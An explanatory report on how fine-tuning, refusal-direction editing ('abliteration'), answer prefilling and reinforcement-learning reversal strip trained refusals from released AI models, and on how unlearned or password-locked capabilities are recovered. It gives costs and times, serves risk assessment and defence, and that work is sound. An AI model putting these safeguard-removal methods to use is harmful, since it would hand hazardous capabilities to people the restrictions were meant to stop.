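# Fine-tuning that removes restrictions from released AI models or restores missing capabilities

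## Released models, fine-tuning and the kinds of restriction

AI developers often release models with some behaviours or capabilities deliberately restricted. A model may refuse to discuss weapons, or its developer may have kept hazardous biology out of its training text. Fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a relatively small set of examples or tasks, can remove some of these restrictions and supply some of the missing capabilities. Anyone deciding whether a restricted model is acceptable therefore needs to know how much work it would take to undo the restrictions.

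### How a model acquires a restriction

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a layered network. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

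Developers train AI models in stages. Pretraining runs the network through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but mostly continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers, or they let it attempt tasks and reward successful attempts, a method called reinforcement learning. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests that it could otherwise answer, is usually part of post-training.

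An outsider who fine-tunes a model trains the same weights with the same kind of algorithm as the developer, but on different examples. A developer who trains a model to refuse therefore has no separate way to protect that refusal from further training. The outsider needs access to the weights, or to a service that will train them on request.

### Hosted models and published files

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls. Users send it requests through an app or a programming interface (an API) but never hold the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and alter them. Some developers offer something in between, such as an API that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. Others go further than open weights and also publish the training data and code. "Open source" in the strict sense usually means more than open weights.

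Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that after release a host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can't do any of these things with a copy that someone has downloaded.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no way to reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from the public repository Hugging Face. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases.

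A repository can still take a model down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post from August 2025, notes that halting downloads slows a model's spread, although it cannot reverse the release. Casual users may give up, but determined ones will look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Repairs are also limited, because the publisher of an open-weight model cannot install a fix for everyone at once, as a host can. It has to rely on users to adopt the new version, and users who want the flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

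Hosting a model does not guarantee that its restrictions will hold, either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the protections of a closed model through its fine-tuning API. Unlike with a released model, the host can detect the attempt and close the account.

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back, so the order of release matters. The Chinese company Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in steps in 2026. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-developed.

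### Why changing a model costs so little

Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People who modify a released model do not have to spend that money again, and most of the assessment of restrictions below rests on this fact.

A rough formula shows the size of the gap. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is about

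6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are, near enough, the weights, and a token is a word or piece of a word. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the six: each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network, when the model produces its output, and four on the way back, when the algorithm works out how to correct the weights. Tokens count every time the run uses them, so three passes over the same data triple the figure.

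*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its open-weight Llama 3 family, describes models of three sizes, one of which has 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens, roughly 39 million characters of English, would take 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, operations. A modern accelerator (the specialised chip that does this work) might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and at that speed the job would take 10,500 seconds, just under three hours.

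The same calculation applies to pretraining. *Profiling and optimization of multi-card GPU machine learning jobs* (2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. For 70 billion parameters, that comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The single accelerator would need about 500 years to do this, while ten thousand working together at the same speed would need about 18 days. The pretraining run is 1.5 million times larger than the fine-tuning run because it uses 1.5 million times as many tokens.

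The assumed speed is reasonable for current hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its developers achieved 18 to 21% of a chip's theoretical peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in pretraining, or 4.1 to 4.7 × 10¹⁴. A small job on a poorly tuned machine could run more slowly, but even if the assumed speed were ten times too high, the job would take only a little over a day instead of three hours.

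The estimate leaves out several things, and some of them matter more than the arithmetic it includes:

- Memory. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes before any training starts. Ordinary fine-tuning also has to store a correction and two running averages for every weight, often at higher precision. "Three hours on one accelerator" is a measure of the amount of arithmetic, then, and does not mean that the job fits on one chip.
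- Failed attempts. Few people get the result they want first time. Fifty tries at three hours each would occupy the accelerator for about six days.
- Data. The formula treats 10 million tokens as given. Somebody has to find, write or generate them, and for some restrictions this is the main expense.
- Skill. Someone has to choose the method, notice when the model has got worse at everything else, and check that the forbidden capability really works.

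Many recent models also complicate the formula because they use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the Beam report counts only active parameters. A very large model of this type can require relatively little arithmetic but still need a lot of memory, because the machine has to hold all the weights. Tse and colleagues write that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, which for now concentrates that risk among well-resourced actors.

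### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, solves much of the memory problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights instead. The paper that introduced it, *LoRA* (2021), reported that on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the method could cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three.

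Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67.1 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA instead adds the product of two thin matrices to the original. At rank 16, one measures 8,192 × 16 and the other 16 × 8,192. Their product is a full-sized correction, but training only has to set 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% of the original count. However, the correction can take only a limited range of forms, which widens as the rank increases.

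LoRA also saves arithmetic, though the saving is smaller. Thinking Machines' September 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman, derives it from the same steps that produce the factor of six. For each weight, training does one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, a second pair to pass the error back to earlier layers, and a third pair to calculate the correction to that weight. LoRA doesn't change the original weights, so it can skip nearly all of the last step. This leaves slightly more than two thirds of the work and shortens the three-hour example to about two hours.

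In experiments by Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples, even though it trains far fewer numbers. This held provided that the add-on covered all the layers and the data did not exceed its capacity. Beyond that capacity, LoRA learned less efficiently. The article also gives two rules of thumb for estimating the limit. A network can store about two bits of information per parameter, and memorising text takes about one bit per token. If every matrix in the 70-billion-parameter model had the shape above, a rank-16 add-on would contain some 270 million numbers, with room for roughly 550 million tokens. This estimate is crude, since the storage figure describes very long training on artificial data. Still, it is many times the 10 million tokens of the example and far below the 15 trillion tokens of a pretraining corpus.

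Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, so equal test scores do not make the resulting models equivalent. An evaluator who has tried only LoRA has therefore not ruled out different results from full fine-tuning.

### The five kinds of restriction

This suggests that an assessor should first ask exactly what the restricted model lacks. That determines what someone must supply to undo the restriction, and so gives a first idea of the conversion cost, meaning the money, computing, data, skill and time needed to turn the permitted form into the forbidden one.

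| State of the restricted model | What a modifier has to supply |
|---|---|
| The limit lies outside the weights | Nothing; leave the limit out |
| It can, but declines | A small change in behaviour |
| It can, but the ability is hidden or unlearned | A way to bring the ability back out |
| It lacks a skill, such as tool use | Practice with feedback, or a skilled model to copy |
| It never saw the material | The material itself |

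The order is roughly from cheap to expensive, although the last two rows can change places.

**Limits outside the weights.** A host can add filters, which are separate programs that screen requests to a model and its answers. Users can get past these filters only by tricking them. If the developer publishes the same filters with the weights, anyone who downloads the model can choose not to run them. Casper and colleagues call such safeguards trivial to disable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same view. People who run the model on their own computers can also turn off the invisible marks that some hosts add to output to show that a machine produced it.

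Licences are another kind of restriction. Meta, for example, attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models. These conditions can matter a good deal to a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they don't change what the model can do. Tse and colleagues also note that use restrictions do not reliably survive when people modify a model and upload the result.

External limits are still worth having because they prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give honest developers something to build on. But these benefits don't show whether a restriction will hold against someone who wants to remove it. To judge that, an assessor should examine the weights alone, with the filters off and the licence ignored. Chips that run encrypted weights only for an authorised user might one day change this, but Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated the approach on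 a frontier-sized model.

**The model can answer but is trained to refuse.** Meta trained Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid this training with LoRA for under $200 of computing. The low price makes sense because the model already had the knowledge and language to answer, and fine-tuning only had to change when it used them. This is consistent with the estimate above that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a thousand examples of 500 tokens each would take about nine minutes on one accelerator.

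**The model can do the task, but the ability is hidden or unlearned.** Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge that a model has acquired, but a model can stop showing knowledge without losing it. Tse and colleagues describe research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten *unrelated* examples broke leading unlearning methods. The examples did not contain the hazardous material, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights. To find out how readily training brings back hidden abilities, researchers also build password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a set phrase. Bringing out a capability that a model has but does not show is called elicitation, and where it works it may take no more work than removing a refusal. If the unlearning did erase knowledge, restoring the capability is harder. An assessor cannot tell which is true just because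 the developer calls the knowledge "unlearned".

**It lacks a skill.** A model can know a lot about a kind of work and still do it poorly. The most important case for policy is agentic skill, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to results. An agent also needs a scaffold, ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold is separate from the weights, so a developer who leaves out only the scaffold restricts very little. Leaving out the skill restricts more, because the modifier has to train it into the weights.

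The closest well-measured case involves reasoning rather than tool use. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model with about 8 billion parameters, on mathematical problems, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to backtrack and check its own work, and training with LoRA worked as well as full fine-tuning. In a similar experiment, Llama-3.1-8B made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. If each attempt yields one bit of information (right or wrong), the model had to absorb only about 320,000 bits, while even the smallest possible LoRA add-on has about 3 million trainable numbers.

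So the change in the weights can be small, but producing it takes more work because the model has to generate all those attempts. Generating each token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If each attempt ran to 1,000 tokens, the total for a model of this size would be about 14 hours on the accelerator assumed earlier, and probably more, since generation tends to use chips less efficiently. That is several times the computing time of the fine-tuning example, on a model about a ninth as large. The modifier also needs tasks that a computer can mark.

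One short cut is to fine-tune a model on the output of another that already has the missing capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly spent about $10,000 fine-tuning its model DeepSeek-V3 on the reasoning of its model R1, and that V3 acquired much of R1's ability in mathematics and coding. It is uncertain how far these results carry over to long tasks that use tools, because such tasks are slower to run and harder to grade.

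Data filtering removes selected material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford trained models on text with material on biological hazards removed. In their tests, filtering was more than ten times as effective against adversarial fine-tuning as defences added after training, and it did not significantly reduce performance elsewhere. Someone modifying a filtered model cannot rely on drawing out knowledge it already has, because it has little knowledge of the removed material. They have to find that material, judge whether it is right and train the model on enough of it. When a whole field of knowledge is missing, this starts to resemble pretraining, where LoRA does worst.

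Users can get around data filtering without changing the model's weights, by putting a missing document into the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool. Results also vary between developers. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific domains seems to produce durable limits, but that filtering was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss.

### Who pays the conversion cost

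How hard a conversion is also depends on who attempts it. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who use ready-made tools and do not modify weights; skilled developers with a single machine and public LoRA software; professional teams able to do full fine-tuning and build agents; and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. A simple approach, perhaps too simple, would be to match each restriction to the weakest group that could break it and count only that group and those above it.

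Only one person or team has to remove an open-weight model's safeguards for many others to benefit. A professional team can publish the altered model, and ordinary users can then download and run it. With LoRA, the team can publish just the add-on, which is a small fraction of the model's size. If conversion is difficult or expensive, fewer people can make the first unrestricted copy, and it may take longer to appear. That does little to limit who uses the copies afterwards, unless the maker keeps the result private or the model is too large for most people to run.

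Most releases combine several restrictions, and each has to be classified separately. A model may come with a filter, a licence, trained refusals and gaps in its training data. Removing the first two takes no effort and removing the refusals takes little, so any lasting protection depends on the gaps. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often don't state in the documents accompanying their models how much data they filtered out, so an outsider may be unable to tell a model that never learned something from one that learned it but doesn't show it.

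## Judging a restriction that rests on trained refusals

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so undoing the training costs little. People have stripped the refusals from almost every popular open-weight model, and the cost of doing so has fallen from hundreds of dollars in 2023 to almost nothing. An assessor should therefore assume that an open-weight model's refusals will be removed soon after release, and judge the model by what it can do without them.

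### The first words of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so if an answer opens with "I cannot", the natural continuation is a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed how heavily refusal training relies on this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They put 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, that share fell to 2.1%.

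Qi and colleagues also compared how likely the trained and untrained models were to produce each successive token of a harmful answer. The models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the way developers train refusals. People who write example answers for a model refuse at the start, because nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then changes their mind. When a model instead learns from rewards for its own answers, it soon begins every response to a risky request with a refusal, so training rarely corrects what it would have written after a different opening.

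Removing the refusals therefore requires changing only a small part of the model's behaviour. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The updates changed the opening tokens of the model's answers most.

People who run a model themselves may not need to train it, because they can write the start of its answer. In the same study, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over half when the researchers supplied enough opening tokens of a harmful reply.

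Developers can train a model to keep suppressing unsafe text beyond the first words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training material in stages made this suppression 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens. That should help against people who tamper with the opening words, but it doesn't show that the refusals would survive deliberate retraining.

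### The internal signal for refusal

The second explanation concerns what happens inside the model before it writes anything. Each layer of the network turns a request into a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that the further a point lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly that concept is present.

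In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction of this kind in all 13 open-weight chat models they tested, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Suppressing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

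A small edit to the weights, now known as abliteration, can permanently suppress a model's refusals. It requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers, which removes two of the main expenses of converting a model.

After the edit, Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4% of a standard set of harmful requests when it received its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation, but with 62.9% when it didn't. For Qwen 72B the figures were almost the same, at 78.0% with the system prompt and 79.2% without it. The edited Llama model looked robust largely because of its system prompt, which anyone running the model can leave out, so an evaluator should test without it.

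*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that control refusal independently, as well as whole regions of the space in which every direction controls refusal. At least part of the difference from Arditi and colleagues' earlier results probably comes from a better search method rather than a more complex mechanism in newer models, because both studies examined Llama 3 8B. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that each had its own direction but all shared a common core. An edit aimed at one direction may therefore leave some refusals in place.

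Recognising harm also appears to be separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and others in which a model could internally recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. So removing the refusal need not damage the model's understanding of the subject.

The evidence is mixed on whether refusal is getting harder to remove, as it might be if it has several components. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five newer models or groups of models with their predecessors. Methods that target refusal directions left more refusals in the newer model in four of the five comparisons, but the increase was statistically clear in only two. The largest increase was 36.9 percentage points, for the OLMo models. The comparisons ranked differently under another removal method, which left 34.4 points more refusals in the newer Qwen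 model than in the older one, but left only 0.6% in the newer Gemma model, compared with 26.6% in its predecessor. A developer's report that a model resisted removal therefore shows only that it resisted the methods tried.

### How the cost fell

The early attacks used ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, published in 2023 by Xiangyu Qi and others, in which ten such examples were enough to compromise GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. The same year, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B, in the work mentioned earlier, for under $200. The two prices are hard to compare because the first is what OpenAI charged a customer for a very small job, while the second covers computing for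 a large model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves.

*Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a report from Palisade Research, describes using standard methods on a single chip to remove the trained refusals from two Llama 3 models. The 8-billion-parameter model took five minutes and cost under $0.50, and the 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute and 30 minutes. The smaller model's refusals could also be removed in half an hour on a free online service. The output was an add-on of less than 100 megabytes that other people could attach to their own copy of the model.

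Taken at face value, the two upper limits on cost for a 70-billion-parameter model, $200 and $2.50, imply an eightyfold fall in about a year. But Volkov fine-tuned on thousands of question-and-answer pairs from earlier projects, and the price doesn't include the labour of assembling them.

Once computing was this cheap, further savings could only be small. The more important changes since then have been in how much data and skill the fine-tuning takes and how large a model people can alter.

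Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, needed only one prompt, with no sample answer, to remove the refusals from 15 models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Their method reverses a kind of reinforcement learning that developers commonly use to improve a model's behaviour. The model produces several answers to the prompt, a second model scores them, and training favours the answers that comply. The models largely kept their performance on six general benchmarks. Microsoft (2026), the researchers' employer, reports that the prompt concerned a fairly mild kind of harm, yet gpt-oss-20b became more compliant across every category of a broad safety test. The method saves the effort of collecting examples but uses more computing, since the models have to write and score many answers.

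Removing refusals also takes less skill than it used to. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice reported tests of altered models, in an article The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The article gives examples of what altered models would answer but no success rates, so it is weak evidence about how capable they were. It is better evidence that ready-made software has put the task within reach of ordinary users.

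Altered copies also appear sooner after a model's release. Volkov counted 20 days between the release of Llama 3 70B and the first high-quality public version without refusals. The creator of the tool used in the newspaper's test claims to have removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He says people have made more than 3,500 altered models with the tool. Google told the newspaper that abliteration was a known technical challenge for all open models.

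A model's size offers less protection than one might expect. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied abliteration to 24 open-weight models, the largest being Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters. The three work at Cracken AI, which wants models for authorised hacking, and they tried to remove refusals about cybersecurity while keeping the others. Kimi K2's refusal rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on their own test, but only from 88% to 51% on requests from public benchmarks.

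The researchers observed that an altered model complied most with requests similar to those they had used to design the edit, and less with requests that differed more, which probably explains the gap. The edit was also less selective than intended. On their own test, refusals of requests that violate privacy fell from 100% to 44%. People who don't care about selectivity can remove more refusals. Public "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 refuse only 0 to 20% of requests in each subject, according to the same paper.

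The whole study took about 600 chip-hours, which would cost $6,000 even at an assumed $10 an hour, or an average of $250 per model. Memory is a bigger obstacle for most people. Kimi K2's weights take up more than 1.1 terabytes, and the researchers used a machine with eight high-end accelerators. An ordinary user can't easily alter a model this large at home and would depend on a copy that someone else had altered.

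The selective edit had little effect on some of the 24 models. Refusals did not change in Mistral Large and fell by only 1.4 points in Qwen3-14B, compared with 38.9 points in the smaller Qwen3-8B. The researchers link these differences to the type of safety training, but both Qwen models are listed with the same type, which is a reason to be cautious about that explanation. They also acknowledge that other available tools remove Mistral Large's refusals on all subjects, so its apparent resistance was only to this one edit.

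### Losing refusals by accident

People who fine-tune a model for ordinary work can weaken its refusals without meaning to. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on maths problems and, separately, on writing database queries, with no harmful examples in either set. They then tested the models with harmful requests and compared the results with those for models trained on 100 harmful examples.

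| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| Maths, 20 passes over the data | 14.5% | 42.0% | 31.6% |
| Database code, 20 passes | 45.0% | 62.4% | 52.8% |
| Harmful examples, 5 passes | 95.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

*Share of harmful requests that the model answered, as measured by Zhang and colleagues.*

Twenty passes is a lot of training, but Llama 3.1 8B already answered 28.5% of the harmful requests after five passes over the database examples. The code set was several times larger than the maths set, so the results don't establish that learning to code weakens refusals more than learning maths does.

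Zhang and colleagues explain the loss by the directions of the weight updates made during training. Updates that preserve refusals lie within a narrow set of directions, and updates that improve performance on the new task often point partly the opposite way. Training that improves the model at the task therefore tends to make it refuse less, which is why the problem worsens as training continues, even though nothing in the data encourages harmful answers.

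A company that adapts an open-weight model for its database staff could publish a version with badly weakened refusals without noticing, because the model would still do its intended job well. The original model's safety results don't carry over to the adapted version. Microsoft recommends running safety tests alongside the usual capability tests whenever a team adapts a model, and an assessor can reasonably ask for both sets of results for the adapted version.

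### What removal does to ability and judgement

Removing a model's refusals lowers its scores on general tests only slightly. A large loss of capability would have given some protection even after the refusals were gone. Hadetskyi and colleagues tested 24 models on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. The largest drop was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.006.

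*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a similar result and gives a legitimate reason for removing refusals. Courts have to translate and summarise accounts of violent crime, and a model that refuses or softens them is poorly suited to that work. Abliteration cut the share of summaries with softened content from 12.3% to 3.7%. Translation quality fell by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale, and scores on three general tests moved by at most one point. But the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. A publicly available altered version of the same base model complied with 82.5%, which again shows how much the result depends on the method of removal.

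In the court study, the score did fall by 7.1 points on one general test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Wollschläger and colleagues found the same problem in seven models, where the standard way of suppressing refusal lowered the score by 3.0 to 8.3 points. A more precise method reduced the loss by 40% on average. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from imprecise editing, and it may shrink as the tools improve.

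Specialist skills may be affected differently from general ones. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), partly removing a model's refusals left its score on one specialist military test almost unchanged but lowered its score on another by 16.2%. The researchers suspected that their specialist tasks differed too much from the material used to tune the edit, and did not think they could interpret the change. An evaluator worried about a particular field has to test that field, because an exam average can stay stable despite a loss there.

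Exams of this kind also reveal little about how a model makes decisions. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked original and altered versions of two models to predict whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall. The models made 21,600 decisions in all, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks, and both versions of each model received identical information. The original models never refused this task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Yet the altered version of Gemma 4 predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen3 7.4 points more often. Neither version of either model had any real skill at predicting the market.

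Other changes were less consistent. The altered Qwen model expressed more confidence in its decisions, while the altered Gemma model expressed slightly less. Both used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own choices, but this finding is tentative because Fafuła finalised the word list after seeing the data. The optimism result is firmer because he had specified it in advance. Still, the paper is a draft by one researcher and covers two model families. One supplier made both altered versions, so the shift could come from that supplier's editing rather than from abliteration in general.

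The result matters most when someone uses an altered model as an agent, because a small bias in each decision could add up over a long task. An optimistic agent might make more mistakes, or it might persist where a cautious one would have stopped. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so the result is no reason to think that the altered model would be less dangerous.

### Why fewer refusals do not prove dangerous competence

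Most of the studies above measured whether a model tried to answer, not whether its answer would work. Hadetskyi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for 31 typical patterns, such as "I cannot". A vague, irrelevant or wrong answer is not counted as a refusal if it contains none of these patterns, while an answer that apologises and then complies may be. Volkov warns that a model with a high attack success rate, the usual measure in this field, may produce gibberish.

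Some researchers check whether each answer is unsafe as well as whether it is a refusal. Arditi and colleagues used another model to classify answers as safe or unsafe. This catches nonsense and evasions, but it doesn't establish that the content is correct. Confident instructions with one crucial mistake may look just as harmful as correct ones.

A model that has stopped refusing may still give wrong answers, as Russinovich (2026) shows in *Fool's Gold*. As an experimental defence, he trained models to behave normally until someone strips their refusals, and then to give fluent answers containing a serious error. Seven of the eight models met his criteria. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers to hazardous requests contained what a judging model considered a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. Counting refusals would miss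 this difference, because both groups had stopped refusing. An answer in which the judging model found no fatal flaw could still be wrong.

It is sensible to start by assuming that an ordinary model, which nobody has trained to mislead attackers, keeps whatever hazardous knowledge it had when its refusals are removed. Its general abilities survive almost intact, and there is no obvious reason why its hazardous knowledge should disappear when the rest remains. A small model with little specialist knowledge may have had little hazardous knowledge to begin with, and removing its refusals won't add any.

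To measure that level, an evaluator needs specialists, or some other reliable check, to judge whether answers are correct and complete. Because the original model refuses the hazardous task, there is no "before" score to compare against. The evaluator can instead compare the two versions on harmless tasks that require the same knowledge, which both will attempt. If the modified model does as well as the original, removing the refusals probably left the relevant competence intact. If it does worse, the evaluator should try other removal methods before concluding that the competence is lost, since one crude edit may have caused the damage.

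The number of attempts also matters. A model that answers correctly one time in ten is much more useful to someone who can recognise the correct answer than to someone who cannot. A single percentage for refusals, or even for correct answers, does not show this difference.

### Fine-tuning services for closed models

When a company fine-tunes a closed model on a customer's examples, refusals in the customised version have the same weakness as those in an open-weight model. The ten-example experiment on GPT-3.5 used a fine-tuning service of this kind. More recently, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used training samples with harmless content to substantially weaken the safety of 16 models, including closed Gemini and GPT models (*LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*).

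Checking uploads for dangerous material would have a fair chance of catching a file of harmful questions and answers, but it would be much less likely to catch samples that contain nothing dangerous. The accidental losses described above raise the same problem, since a customer who uploads an innocent file of maths problems can end up with a less safe model.

The host has other options because it runs the training. In the arrangement that Zhang and colleagues study, the customer chooses the data but cannot change the training method, so the host can mix in examples of refusals or limit how far the customer's data moves the model. The researchers tested four existing protections of this sort on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 harmful examples. After five passes through the data, the protected models answered between 4.6% and 25.4% of harmful requests, compared with 95.5% for the unprotected model. After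 20 passes, they answered between 26.4% and 64.7%. A host that relies on such methods should also limit how long customers can train.

A company that lets customers fine-tune its closed model can test each customised version before the customer gets access, and can screen or withdraw it later, as with any hosted model. Customers also cannot abliterate the model, because they never hold the weights. The publisher of an open-weight model can test its own release, but it has no access to the versions other people make, and someone who wants to remove refusals will not choose a training method that protects them.

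These controls work only if the host uses them, so an assessor of a closed model should find out whether customers can fine-tune it, which versions the host tests before deployment, and whether the filters on the standard model also cover the customised ones.

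## Judging a restriction that hides or unlearns a capability

Some developers say they have removed a dangerous capability from a model, not just taught it to refuse, so fine-tuning has nothing to restore. Researchers have tested this claim repeatedly since 2024, and for the best-known unlearning methods it has mostly been false. A small amount of fine-tuning usually restored the capability, often with text that didn't contain the supposedly removed knowledge. An assessor should therefore treat an unlearned capability as hidden unless the developer has good evidence that it is gone.

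### Eliciting a capability and teaching one

Fine-tuning can raise a model's test score by teaching it something new or by eliciting an ability its weights already contain. Teaching usually takes far more resources, because whoever is modifying the model has to obtain the missing material.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the capability. For example, it can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French dictionary. It is therefore hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, because someone may later find a prompt that works.

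A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the capability was hidden rather than removed, since the training examples may have contained the answers. Researchers have addressed this by deliberately hiding a known capability and then trying to recover it, and by fine-tuning models that had undergone unlearning on text that leaves out the answers.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one otherwise. In the coding experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with about one billion unless the prompt contained the password. The password contains no knowledge of programming, so the model's score with the password measures the ability in its weights. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the password to see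 how much of that ability they could recover.

On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Restoring performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a full worked answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

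Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked the others too, even when the researchers had used a different password for each subject. Someone might therefore be able to restore a dangerous capability using demonstrations of a harmless one, if the same lock covers both. Fine-tuning on a subject that the lock had never covered was not very effective.

Elicitation failed, or only partly worked, in several cases:

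- When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, fine-tuning never reached the level that the model showed with the password. The model probably couldn't imitate the example explanations well.
- Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, produced results better than Llama 7B's own but often far below the hidden level, however many the researchers used.
- With no demonstrations at all, they rewarded correct answers instead. This recovered most of the ability in coding when the locked model's ordinary answers were good enough to build on. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model rarely hit on a correct solution that training could reward.

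Restoring a skill is harder for a modifier who can neither demonstrate it nor find examples of it by chance. This difficulty may become important if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of any available expert, but it offers little protection against restoring abilities that people can already demonstrate.

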